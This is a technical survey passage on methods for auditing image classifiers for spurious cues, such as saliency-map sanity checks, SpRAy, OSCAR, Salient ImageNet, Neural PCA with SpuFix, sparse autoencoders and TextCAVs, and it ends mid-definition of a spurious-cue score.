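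The problem is worse when the cue and the object occupy the same pixels. Achara and colleagues point out that the staining, colour calibration, resolution and texture of a tissue slide or skin photograph can reveal its source. A highlighted tumour could therefore mean that the network has learned either the shape of the cells or one hospital's stain.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) addresses this by running feature visualisation on a photograph instead of on noise. The program changes the photograph to raise a chosen logit, while a penalty limits the changes. The inspector then looks at what the program exaggerated. The result depends heavily on the strength of the penalty, and the useful range differs between networks.

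### Checking that the map depends on the network

A heatmap can outline the object neatly and still depend very little on what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones layer by layer, starting nearest the class scores, and recomputed the heatmaps at each stage until all the weights were random. They also trained networks on shuffled labels to more than 95% training accuracy and compared their heatmaps with those of networks trained on the true labels. If a heatmap explains what a network has learned, it should change substantially in both tests.

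Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. The maps from the two methods that failed hardly changed however many layers the researchers randomised. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that draws outlines and needs no training.

The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input were mixed. The outline of a bird was still visible in the maps after several blocks of the network had been randomised, because both methods multiply gradients by the picture. But the signs of the scores were scrambled, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero once the researchers took signs into account. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst judging such a map by eye alone could mistake it for a legitimate one.

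If a heatmap looks the same for a trained network and one with random weights, it will probably also look the same for a classifier that relies on the arm and one that doesn't, so it is unlikely to reveal that training mishap.

#### What critics have replied

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that a good map should depend on the weights, but object to using the check on its own to rank or discard methods. Their clearest argument concerns the structural similarity index, one of the measures the 2018 paper used to compare maps. The index depends on how much two maps vary together, and random noise does not vary with anything. A method that produced pure noise would therefore score close to the best possible result. Gradient maps are noisy, so some of their success in the check may come from the noise.

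They also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to a stretch of grass, the layers above can't either, so the map should not highlight the grass. After the researchers randomised a single layer in one ResNet, the logits were still clearly correlated with their old values, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

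Finally, they compared the check with a test that covers regions with blurred patches and measures how well the map predicts the effect on the output. On this test, guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation clearly beat the plain gradient, integrated gradients and gradient times input. Five of the six researchers also worked on the 2019 paper by Lapuschkin and colleagues, which relies on relevance propagation, so they have some stake in this result. Their argument about noise is mathematical, so it doesn't depend on that stake.

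Doubts about guided backpropagation remain, because the argument about lower layers does not explain why its maps stayed the same even when every layer was random. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) offers a partial explanation. It tested the method on pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object and gave visibly different maps for a random network. The method can apparently pick out one of two separate objects, but in a photograph of a single object it may do little more than trace the outline.

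Researchers still use the check, but they take more care over how they measure similarity. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out the structural similarity index because of the criticism by Binder and colleagues. *qZACH-ViT* shows how much the choice of measure can matter. After randomisation, one kind of map shared only about 11% of its top tenth of patches with the original, when chance alone would give 10%. Yet its cosine similarity with the original was 0.963, which by itself would look like a clear failure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the checks necessary but not sufficient, which seems right. A team can use them to rule out a method, but passing doesn't show that the method will reveal a spurious cue.

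### From single maps to an audit

Nobody is going to study a heatmap for every training photograph of a class. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, to sort the maps so that a person only has to look at a few groups. It has five steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class, using relevance propagation.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size and shape.
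3. Group them by spectral clustering, which links maps that resemble each other and looks for sets with many links inside and few between them.
4. Decide how many groups to take seriously from the eigenvalues that the clustering produces, since a large gap between two successive eigenvalues indicates well-separated groups.
5. Have a person inspect each group and judge whether its maps centre on the object.

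The best-known result, which concerns horses, comes from a comparison of two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs covering 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of the image statistically. The older classifier scored well below the network on average (60 against 72) but almost matched it on horses (80 against 82).

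The older classifier's heatmaps for horses were warmest in the lower left corner, over a line of text naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. When the researchers edited the tag out of a horse photograph, the older classifier no longer labelled it a horse, and when they added one to a picture of a sports car, it labelled the car a horse. Removing the tag had virtually no effect on the neural network. Lapuschkin and colleagues think the older classifier was more vulnerable partly because it computes separate features for fixed areas of the image, which makes it easy to rely on a corner. The neural network had also been trained on the much larger ImageNet before it was trained on these photographs.

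The researchers first saw the horse tag in individual heatmaps, although people often cite it as a success for SpRAy. SpRAy then sorted the horse maps into four groups: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the tag in upright photographs, and the tag in wide ones. These groups usefully showed that the classifier recognised horses in several ways. But the tag ended up in two of them, probably because shrinking the maps to one shape moved it to different places. A cue that can appear anywhere in the frame, such as an arm, may not form a group.

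SpRAy itself discovered a fault in the neural network, which accepts only square images. The researchers had padded their photographs to fit by repeating the pixels at the border. Around aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, and the network had learned to use them to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed this. When they changed the padding, the network's output changed strongly. This is better evidence for SpRAy than the horse tag, because the researchers had introduced the fault themselves and did not suspect it.

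Lapuschkin and colleagues also argue that the tag had gone unnoticed for almost a decade and probably would have remained so without such methods. This seems partly overstated, because one horse photograph in five had a tag, and anyone who browsed a few dozen of them might well have seen it, although they wouldn't have known that a classifier relied on it.

### Comparing maps with the outline of the object

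If someone has already marked where the object is, a program can do part of the inspector's job. Kang and colleagues used the boxes that annotators had drawn around objects in ImageNet's validation photographs. Their vision transformers cut each photograph into 196 tokens. The program deletes one token at a time and records how far the probability of the correct class falls:

Δₖ = ŷ − ŷ₋ₖ

It then compares the influence of tokens outside the box with that of tokens inside it. One score divides the average influence outside by the average inside, similar to a ratio that Lapuschkin and colleagues had computed from relevance maps. Another divides the largest influence outside by the largest inside. A value above 1 means the network relied more on something outside the box.

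Kang and colleagues set aside 11,221 photographs in which the box filled nearly the whole frame, and applied the scores to three networks of the same design trained in different ways. On photographs that all three classified correctly, the score based on the largest influence averaged 0.64 for the network trained on labels in the ordinary way. For the two networks first trained without labels, it averaged 0.35 (DINO) and 0.68 (MAE). The way a network is trained can therefore affect how much it relies on the surroundings.

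The classes "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball" had the highest averages in all three networks, between 2.6 and 5.0. Neuhaus and colleagues also concluded that their classifiers had never learned to recognise the puck. Some individual photographs scored highly because of a watermark.

Small objects raise this score for another reason, though. If the box covers a single token, the program divides the largest of 195 influences by a single influence, and the result would often exceed 1 even if the influences were random. A high value for ping-pong balls is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Kang and colleagues add that some boxes are wrong or incomplete, such as one that marks only a few plants in a field of rapeseed. A box can also cover too much. One drawn around a dumbbell may well include the hand holding it, which the program would count as part of the object.

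### Testing for an attribute that someone suspects

Inspectors can use SpRAy and the token method without naming a cue beforehand. OSCAR, which Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues presented in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (December 2025), requires them to name one, but it can measure how closely the classifier's attention follows the suspected attribute, even when people can't see the cue.

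Suppose a team suspects that a classifier for blond hair relies on gender. OSCAR compares three networks:

- the audited model, which predicts hair colour and may have learned from unbalanced data
- an attribute model, which predicts gender
- a reference model, which predicts hair colour but learned from data in which gender and hair colour are roughly independent

The program computes heatmaps for all three on the same test images, divides each map into regions, and ranks the regions by their average score. It takes the median rank of each region over all the images, which gives one ranking per model. The audited model and the attribute model might agree simply because both look at the face and not the wall behind it. To allow for this, the program uses linear regression to remove from both rankings whatever the reference model's ranking predicts, and correlates what is left:

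ρ = corr(e_audited, e_attribute)

This is a partial correlation. A high value means the audited model differs from the reference model in the same regions that the attribute model uses. Mapping each region's contribution to ρ shows where this agreement occurs.

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on hair colour and gender in photographs of celebrities, on fluid around the lungs and sex in chest X-rays, and on Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans. In the photographs and X-rays, they made the cue almost perfectly predictive, with only 25 exceptions in each of the two rarer groups and 4,975 images in each of the more common ones. The partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.97 across all three datasets. It fell as they added exceptions to the training data, moving towards zero for the X-rays and becoming negative for the celebrity photographs.

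They also trained a simple classifier to read gender from the audited model's penultimate layer. It worked almost equally well whether the audited model was trained on skewed or balanced data. This means a network can contain information about an attribute without relying on it for the prediction. OSCAR's correlation did distinguish between training on skewed data and training on balanced data.

There is also some evidence that the maps mark regions that matter. The researchers used them to weaken the audited model's response to suspect regions and strengthen its response to others. For one network trained on the celebrity photographs, this raised worst-group accuracy from 21% to 75%. With shuffled versions of the map, it stayed at 21% on average. The same procedure made little difference on the X-rays, raising worst-group accuracy by four points in one network and lowering it by one point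 in another.

OSCAR assumes that a given region shows roughly the same thing in every image. That holds for cropped faces and chest X-rays but not for dumbbells photographed from all sides. Its significance test also shuffles regions as if they were independent, but neighbouring regions tend to have similar scores, so the test may overstate the significance of the agreement.

#### Grouping images by recurring pattern

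One ranking for a whole dataset can hide a cue that matters only in some images. In August 2026 Achara and colleagues therefore extended OSCAR to score each image x separately:

ρ_sc(x) = corr(r_u|w, r_v|w)

Here u, v and w are the audited, attribute and reference models' rankings of regions in that image, and r_u|w is what remains of u after removing what w predicts. A corresponding score measures agreement with the reference model after allowing for the attribute model. The program turns both scores into maps and looks for eight recurring patterns, which the researchers call shortcut groups. An image can belong to several groups to different degrees.

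They applied this to the celebrity photographs, the chest X-rays, birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, tissue slides from several hospitals, and skin lesions from two sources. To test whether the groups were useful, they estimated each group's error rate on half of the test images and used it to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest fifth contained between 31.5% (skin lesions) and 73.8% (birds) of the errors, depending on the dataset and network, compared with 20% expected from a random selection. When they retrained the networks, however, only 26% to 53% of the selected images stayed the same. The method is therefore better for finding a risky set of images to review than for establishing that a particular image is affected.

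Hiding regions gave less encouraging results. For one network on the bird images, hiding the regions tied to the task lowered accuracy by 26.5 points, compared with 8.7 for random regions, while hiding the suspected shortcut regions raised it by 1.3. But if those shortcut regions had contained the whole cue, hiding them should also have narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups. The gap narrowed in only 5 of 20 combinations of dataset, network and map type, and it always widened on the tissue slides. Changing activations inside the network worked better. With maps for the shortcut groups, weakening activations in suspect regions and strengthening them in task regions narrowed the average gap in all ten combinations of dataset and network, though sometimes by a point or less.

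A bright region in these maps is not necessarily one that the classifier relied on, because a region can contribute positively either when the audited and attribute models both rank it higher than the reference model would predict or when both rank it lower.

Both versions of the method require the team to name the attribute and label it in thousands of images, because two of the three networks can't be trained without those labels. A team with such labels could instead measure accuracy separately for each combination of class and attribute, which is simpler and directly shows whether the classifier does worse on some groups. The maps then help to locate the cause. For teams that don't yet suspect a particular attribute, Achara and colleagues propose first running other tools that search for sets of images with unusually many errors, and then testing, one at a time, the attributes those sets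 suggest.

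## Listing the features a class relies on across a whole dataset

OSCAR works only after someone has named a cue, and for a classifier with 1,000 classes nobody can guess what each class relies on. Several research groups instead pick a handful of candidate features per class from the 2,048 in a network's penultimate layer. For each feature, they show a person the photographs that activate it most, along with heatmaps and copies altered to exaggerate the feature. The person then labels the feature core or spurious for that class. An activation atlas also covers a whole layer, but the inspector has to find the parts that matter to a given class.

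### Starting from the errors

Singla, Nushi and colleagues, in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, begin with the photographs that a classifier gets wrong. Their tool, Barlow, handles one class at a time:

1. Run the photographs of the class through an adversarially trained network and record the activations in its penultimate layer.
2. Keep the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the classifier under inspection was right or wrong.
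3. Fit a decision tree of at most three levels that predicts errors from these features.
4. Show a person the features at which the tree splits.

The adversarially trained network's only role is to detect visual attributes, so the classifier being inspected can be a different network. The researchers chose an adversarially trained network because people can recognise its features more easily when a program exaggerates them.

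An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 30.9% of ImageNet's purse photographs. Among the photographs where a feature that responds to buckles was weak, the error rate rose to 41.8%, and these photographs contained 64% of the errors. A buckle is arguably part of a purse, so the researchers classed it as a core feature on which the network relied too heavily. A dog collar played a similar role for the Rhodesian ridgeback, but they classed it as a spurious cue.

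Singla and colleagues asked 312 crowd workers to judge visualisations of 1,200 features. More than 800 of the features had average ratings above the middle of the scale for both ease of description and confidence. Workers said the heatmaps helped most in 43% of answers, the exaggerated images in 18% and both in 32%. In a second study, 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft each examined two groups of images. Ten could describe the features in both groups and four in only one. One participant noticed that a feature for "seat belt" looked like a hair detector. These results are encouraging evidence that people can interpret such features, but neither study had a known fault to find, so neither gives an error rate.

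Barlow can also miss a cue that appears in every photograph of a class. The classifier may get all those photographs right because of the cue, which then has no link to the errors. Singla and Feizi raise this objection to selecting features by their link with failures. It applies to dumbbells if nearly every photograph of one includes an arm.

### Ranking features by what they add to the class score

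For Salient ImageNet, Singla and Feizi therefore ignored errors and ranked features by their average contribution to the class's logit:

importance of feature j for class i = (mean activation of j) × (weight from j to i)

A feature's mean activation is its average over the training photographs that the network assigns to the class. In an invented example, a feature with a mean activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 contributes 0.6 on average. It ranks above a feature with a mean activation of 0.8 and a weight of 0.5, which contributes 0.4.

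Five crowd workers looked at each of the top five features for 232 classes. They saw the five photographs that activated the feature most, along with their heatmaps and exaggerated versions, next to a description of the class. They then said whether the feature belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. The exaggerated versions sometimes showed what a feature responded to when the heatmap was ambiguous. For example, one heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and only the exaggerated version made clear that the feature responded to the wires.

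By majority vote, 160 of the 1,160 features were spurious, spread over 93 classes. The researchers chose classes on which several networks did especially well or badly, so this proportion is not an estimate for ImageNet as a whole. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five features were spurious. "Space bar" was also among the worst classes in the comparison of token influence with annotators' boxes. Spurious features were more common at the fourth and fifth ranks than at the first three, so a search that stops at five probably misses many.

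The labels save work only if a feature responds to the same thing in photographs that nobody has looked at. For each spurious feature, Singla and Feizi took the 65 photographs of the class that activated it most, and asked other workers to compare the five with the strongest activations with the five with the weakest. For 152 of the 160 features (95%), most workers said the heatmaps marked the same attribute. This is good evidence that five photographs can represent all 65. The comparison doesn't test whether the first workers were right to call the feature spurious, or whether another classifier relies on it.

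To test how much a classifier relied on each feature, the researchers added mild noise to the regions the heatmaps marked. A standard ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the drake photographs correctly. Noise over any spurious feature, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 points, while noise over any core feature, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise over some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20% more than noise over some core feature. The researchers acknowledge that their approach might miss cues that aren't tied to a particular part of the image, such as a person's gender.

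### Sorting photographs by how much of the cue they contain

*Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) extended this labelling to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. People judged 630 of 5,000 class-feature pairs to be spurious, across 357 classes. In a check similar to the earlier one, the heatmaps marked a consistent cue for 95.3% of the pairs.

The researchers then used the spurious features to sort the photographs of each class. A photograph's spuriosity is

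(1/n) Σ (rᵢ(x) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

where the sum runs over the n spurious features of the class, rᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i, and μᵢ and σᵢ are its mean and standard deviation within the class. Otters in water come out at the top of the ranking and otters on land at the bottom. In this way a team can get photographs without the cue from data it already has.

Wang and colleagues tested 89 networks on each of the 357 classes, comparing accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation photographs. Every network did worse on the photographs without the cue, by 10 to 30 percentage points on average. Some of the gap may have other causes, since an otter on land may also be in an unusual pose or half hidden. The gaps varied much more between classes than between networks (3.1 times the variance), and any two networks tended to struggle with the same classes (average correlation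 0.69). Wang and colleagues conclude that the data matter more than the training method. If so, a team can learn a lot about its classifier by inspecting another one trained on the same photographs.

In 15.7% of the classes, accuracy was lower when the spurious cue was prominent. For "car wheel", where the cue was the body of a car, accuracy was 54.2 points lower because the network tended to choose one of the car classes instead. Such errors are unsurprising, since nearly two thirds of the spurious features were core features of another class. Many of them are arguably due to the labels. In the five classes with the largest drops, 80% of the highest-ranked photographs contained objects from several classes, compared with 8% of the lowest-ranked.

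Wang and colleagues also used the ranking to narrow the gap in five networks. They retrained only the final layer of each network, using the 100 lowest-ranked training photographs from each of the 357 classes, which took minutes. This cut the gap by 10 to 20 points and lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on 100 random photographs per class did not close the gap. They used the same features to select the training photographs and to measure the improvement, so a test with independently chosen photographs would be more convincing.

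Teams with little data can skip the adversarial training by taking a network already trained this way on ImageNet, keeping its features fixed and fitting a new final layer for their own task. When Wang and colleagues did this for hair colour in the celebrity photographs, they found features that responded to faces. People in the photographs that activated these features most appeared to share a race, and people in those that activated them least appeared to be of another. This suggests that a classifier could link brown skin with brown hair. Researchers had long used the dataset to study a different cue, gender. Wang and colleagues didn't report accuracy by race, so the link with race is a well-motivated suspicion for now.

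### Neural PCA

Neuhaus and colleagues object that the earlier work does not show whether a cue alone is enough to produce the label. They also object to interpreting units one at a time, because a network with 2,048 units and 1,000 classes has to use many units for several classes, and the top units for one class are often near-duplicates. For "badger", three of the top five units responded most strongly to the same five photographs. For "groom", four units responded to much the same thing, yet the crowd workers had labelled three spurious and one core.

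Their alternative applies principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of finding the main directions in which data vary, to each class separately:

1. For every training photograph x of the class, multiply each penultimate activation by its weight for the class. This gives a list ψ(x) of 2,048 contributions, which add up to the logit minus its constant b.
2. Subtract the average list for the class, ψ̄.
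3. Find the direction v₁ in which the lists vary most, then the direction v₂ at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on.
4. Calculate how much each direction adds to the logit of a given photograph:

αₗ(x) = (sum of the entries of vₗ) × ⟨ψ(x) − ψ̄, vₗ⟩

The angle brackets stand for multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The logit is then exactly

f(x) = Σ αₗ(x) + constant

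Suppose there are two units, and a photograph's contributions exceed the class average by 3 and 1, so its logit is 4 above average. If the two directions are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), the first gives α₁ = 1.4 × 2.6 = 3.64 and the second gives α₂ = 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.36, which sum to 4. If the first direction corresponds to a bird feeder, the feeder accounts for most of the difference between this photograph's logit and the average.

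The directions are at right angles to each other, so they tend to pick out different groups of photographs within a class. For "hummingbird", the second direction responds to feeders. In the network that the crowd workers studied, the top five units for this class all responded to similar photographs, and none revealed the feeder.

#### From components to 322 cues

Each class has 2,048 directions, too many for a person to inspect, so Neuhaus and colleagues used the 128 with the most variance. For each of these, they generated an image by starting from plain grey and making limited changes that raised α. They kept the ten images to which the network gave the highest probability for the class, although the program had optimised only α. If an image shows a feeder and no bird, and the network is still confident that it is a hummingbird, the feeder alone is probably enough to produce that prediction.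 This step again needs an adversarially trained network.

For each class, one researcher looked at the ten images, the five photographs highest in α, and the heatmaps. A component counted as spurious only if all three pointed to something other than the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet, and yielded 337 spurious components. A second person removed 15, leaving 322 in 233 classes. Wang and colleagues found nearly twice as many, but their criteria were looser.

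Neuhaus and colleagues list 46 classes, including "dumbbell", for which they confirmed a cue with photographs and the earlier labelling had reported none. The comparison is not quite fair, because they examined ten candidates per class instead of five and used a different network. But anyone who relied on the earlier list would have concluded that the dumbbell class had no problem.

#### Testing the cues on real photographs

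Adversarially trained networks are poor classifiers, and this one got only 57.4% of ImageNet's test photographs right, so a team would want to know whether better networks rely on the same cues. Neuhaus and colleagues built a test set, Spurious ImageNet, to find out. They chose 100 pairs of class and cue, and for each pair they sorted the nine million photographs in OpenImages, another public collection, by α. From the top of each list they took 75 photographs that two people agreed showed the cue and not the object, and that at least two of four classifiers labelled wrongly. Three of the four classifiers were ordinary networks.

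The photographs reveal two kinds of fault. In the first, the classifier labels bird feeders "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala" when the named object is not in view. In the second, two classes share a cue. Water jets appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so the classifier labels many fountains "fireboat". An ordinary test can reveal the second kind, since it contains fountains. A feeder can cause both kinds, since the classifier also labelled bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although "bee" is an ImageNet class.

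The researchers kept only photographs that two classifiers had already mislabelled, so the set can't show how often a cue alone triggers its class. To avoid that selection, they collected ten photographs each of feeders without hummingbirds, canal-side buildings without gondolas and American flags without flagpoles, and used no network to filter them. The adversarially trained network mislabelled 6, 8 and 7 of them, respectively. The total of 21 out of 30 is high, but it comes from one weak network and three cues that the researchers already knew to be strong.

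The networks were compared on the full set using AUC, the chance that a network gives the class a higher probability for a random test photograph that shows the object than for a random photograph that shows only the cue. A network that ignores the cue should score 1. The adversarially trained network scored 0.279 on "flagpole", so it usually gave that class a higher probability for a flag with no pole than for an actual flagpole.

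Networks with higher overall accuracy tended to score better, and so did those first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet in which flags and bird feeders have their own classes. Part of this lead may be an artefact, since the photographs were chosen to cause errors in four particular networks and might cause fewer in others. A network can also have a high AUC and still mislabel most of the photographs. One strong network scored 0.93 on "quill" but labelled more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting "quill", with only slightly less confidence than it had for real quills. On "puck", a network scored 0.69 and gave the wrong label every time.

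#### Removing a cue without retraining

Because the logit is a sum of contributions, a program can delete the ones that a person has marked as spurious. Neuhaus and colleagues call this repair SpuFix:

f_fixed(x) = f(x) − Σ max(αₗ(x), 0)

The sum includes only the spurious components. A bird feeder in the image can then no longer raise the hummingbird logit. Negative contributions remain because they mean something different.

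For another network, the program looks for the direction in its penultimate layer that varies most closely with α over the training photographs of the class, and removes positive contributions along that direction. Nobody has to label anything again. The results for five of the networks were:

| Network | Test accuracy | Mean AUC | Mean AUC after SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
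| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ViT-B, first trained on ImageNet-21k | 86.0% | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| EVA-G, first trained on other large collections | 89.8% | 0.919 | 0.925 |

The repair lowered the first network's accuracy by 0.6 points and the other networks' accuracy by at most 0.1 points. Neuhaus and colleagues think some of the lost accuracy was undeserved, because in classes such as "puck" the object is often not visible in the test photograph.

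The improvement was large for the network in which people had found the cues and small for the other networks. The α values used to select the test photographs also defined the repair, which favours the method. The 30 unfiltered photographs are a fairer check, and on these the number of wrong labels fell from 21 to 7. SpuFix therefore seems worth applying, given how little effort it takes, but a modern network may still rely on the cue afterwards.

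### Final layers with fewer features

Another way to reduce the reading is to change the classifier so that each class depends on fewer features. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept a trained network's features and refitted its final layer with a penalty on the weights w:

loss + λ × [m Σ|w| + (1 − m) ½ Σw²]

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty and m, between 0 and 1, sets the mix of its two parts. The first part pushes many weights to exactly zero, so a class in ImageNet uses only 20 to 30 features instead of 2,048. For a standard ResNet-50, accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%.

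Wong and colleagues also tested how much of the classifier's behaviour its most heavily weighted features explain. With only the top ten features per class, the sparse version kept an accuracy of 69.8%, while the original fell to 58.5%. When they removed only those ten, the sparse version fell to 10.8%, but the original still reached 55.2%. This is a problem for Salient ImageNet and similar projects, because a person who reads only the top five or ten features of a class in an ordinary network may miss most of the evidence the network uses. These projects rank features by average contribution rather than by weight alone, which may help somewhat.

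People also understood the sparse version better. Crowd workers saw visualisations of five features that the final layer used for a class, but not the class's name, and picked which of three photographs they thought the network would score highest for that class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse version and 36% with the original; guessing would have given 33%.

The sparse version is a different classifier from the original, so findings about one may not hold for the other. Crowd workers had identified chain-link fences as a spurious cue for "ballplayer" and water as one for "snorkel". When the researchers edited these cues into other photographs, the sparse version's prediction changed consistently, but the original's changed only in some cases. A team that inspects the sparse version should either release that version or repeat the tests on the original.

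### What the strongest examples leave out

All these methods show people the photographs that activate a feature most. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, argue that this can hide a bias. They trained a small network to tell squares, ovals and hearts apart, using pictures in which squares tended to be on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. In the case they examined most closely, guessing the shape from its position would be right for about 60% of the training pictures.

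The six pictures with the highest logit for "square" were all large squares, and nothing about them suggested that position mattered. The researchers then took six pictures from around the point where the logit changes sign. Three were other shapes on the left, and some of the squares were away from the left. From these, a viewer could suspect that the network linked squares with the left side. The two sets probably differ because a large, clear square gets a high score wherever it is, while position has a small effect that can decide a doubtful case.

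Six toy pictures of each kind are too few to establish a general rule, and this bias didn't reduce accuracy on a balanced test. The researchers got stronger evidence from the celebrity photographs. They collected those with middling logits for hair colour, removed likely labelling errors and sorted the rest into three clusters. One consisted of blond people with masculine features, which suggested that gender was the cue. When they retrained the final layer on a balanced selection of such photographs, accuracy on the combination of class and cue where the classifier does worst (worst-group accuracy) rose from 47.8% to 85.5%, while average accuracy fell from 95.4% to 90.9%.

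An inspector can follow this advice with little effort. For the dumbbell, images of dumbbells on a bare floor and of flexed arms with no dumbbell would probably fall in the middle of the range, if the collection contains any.

### Searching and naming automatically

Neural PCA gives at most as many directions as the layer has units, and it forces them to be at right angles. A sparse autoencoder has neither restriction. It turns a layer's activations x into a longer list z, from which it then rebuilds x:

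z = max(0, Wx + b), x̂ = Vz + c

Training makes x̂ close to x while penalising the sum of the entries of z, so only a few features are active at once.

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on three image networks. Some of the features extracted from DINOv2, a large vision transformer, matched whole categories, such as whales or woodwind instruments. Across all its layers, 479 of about 490,000 features covered a category almost perfectly, compared with 6 of an equal number of random directions.

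The researchers also trained classifiers on the new features and tested them on unusual pictures. With DINOv2, accuracy rose from 58.2% to 61.8% on a set of difficult photographs but fell from 75.2% to 66.3% on artistic renditions. With a ResNet, accuracy fell on every set. The abstract's statement that these features improve performance on unfamiliar data is therefore too general. An inspector also can't tell from accuracy figures like these which cues the classifier uses.

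Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, addressed that question more directly. He trained a network that recognised 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy, then trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features on the network's last spatial layer. From the 100 most active features, he selected eight that seemed to correspond to recognisable things, such as landing gear, cabin windows and biplane struts. For each feature, he took the 50 image patches that activated it most and made two kinds of change.

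Blurring the patch together with its neighbours changed the predicted family in 22% of cases, compared with 4.5% for blurring an equally large region elsewhere in the same picture. Setting the feature itself to zero inside the network, with the picture unblurred, changed no predictions, even when done at every position. On average, the correct class's logit fell by 4.5 with the blur and by 0.1 with the feature removed.

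Sharma's explanation is that the network spreads its evidence over several features and places. The blurred region covered up to 9 of the 49 cells in the layer's grid, so the blur would have disturbed many features besides the one he had selected. The experiment shows that the regions matter, but it does not support inferring that the classifier relies on a feature because that feature responds to landing gear. The features' names were also approximate. For three of the eight features, all 50 patches came from a single family of aircraft, and the landing-gear feature for the Boeing 737 sometimes responded to the engines. The experiment used one network and eight features chosen by hand, so the result may not hold elsewhere, but it is a good reason to test a repair that removes a single feature before trusting it.

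#### Scoring descriptions in words

A person still had to look at the patches and name the features. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, start from the words instead. They use a model that represents text and images in the same way, such as CLIP, and train a simple linear conversion from its representation to the penultimate layer of the classifier. Any phrase then becomes a direction v in that layer. The classifier's sensitivity to the phrase, for a given class, is

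S = w · v

where w is the list of the class's weights. Once the conversion exists, scoring another phrase requires no photographs, so an inspector can try out ideas as they occur.

The method took third place in a 2024 competition to find implanted faults. Nicolson and colleagues also tested it on a fault they had created themselves. They took a set of chest X-rays and removed every training image of a patient with a collapsed lung but no tube, pacemaker or other device. They trained one classifier on this biased set and one on the full set, then ranked 5,000 sentences from radiologists' reports by S. For "collapsed lung", 44 of the biased classifier's top 50 sentences were about devices, and only 2 were about the condition.

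For the classifier trained on the full set, 13 of the top 50 also concerned devices. Those 13 might be noise, or that classifier might rely on devices too, since many of the patients had them. An inspector with only one classifier would have nothing to compare the 44 with. That number is high enough to raise suspicion by itself, but a smaller bias would be harder to recognise.

The experiment also shows how the fault would have affected scores on a held-out test. The biased classifier's AUC for collapsed lung was 0.81 on test images with the same bias. On the ordinary test images it was 0.68, compared with 0.73 for the other classifier.

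The method can only rank sentences that someone has put on the list, so if no report mentioned a device, the ranking could not identify one. SemanticLens, a system from 2025, starts from the model's units instead. It uses a model such as CLIP to represent the example images for each unit, so that an inspector can search the units by description or look for ones that don't match any expected concept. Because it relies on examples that strongly activate each unit, it probably has the weakness that O'Mahony and colleagues describe.

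Interpretability agents automate the experiments as well. MAIA, which researchers at MIT introduced in 2024, gives a vision-language model tools to collect the images that activate a unit, generate new ones and edit them. The model proposes what the unit responds to, tests the proposal on new images and revises it. In a 2025 successor, the agent also checks whether its conclusion predicts the classifier's scores, and runs more experiments if it doesn't. For the dumbbell, such an agent could compare the scores for dumbbells with and without an arm, although the earlier objection to image generators would apply to its pictures.

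## Confirming a suspected cue by changing the image

An arm in a generated dumbbell, or a warm patch over an arm in a heatmap, suggests that the classifier uses arms to recognise dumbbells, but this hypothesis may be wrong. Adebayo and colleagues found in their 2022 experiments that heatmaps tended to mark a hospital tag even when the network did not use it. To test the hypothesis, a team has to change the cue, leave the rest of the image alone and see whether the prediction changes. Carter and colleagues did this by pasting baseballs into photographs of whales.

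A team can add a human arm to photographs of other things to see whether the arm is enough to trigger the label "dumbbell", or remove the arm from photographs of dumbbells to see whether the prediction needs it. The two tests can give different results. If either an arm or a bar is enough for the network, it labels a sofa "dumbbell" when an arm is added to the photograph, but still recognises a dumbbell when the arm is removed. If the network needs both, the sofa keeps its label and the dumbbell loses it. A team that runs only one of the tests can therefore miss the fault.

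### Adding the cue to images of other classes

Adebayo and colleagues measure the effect of adding a cue with what they call the spurious score:

SC(c, j) = P( f(x + c) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j )

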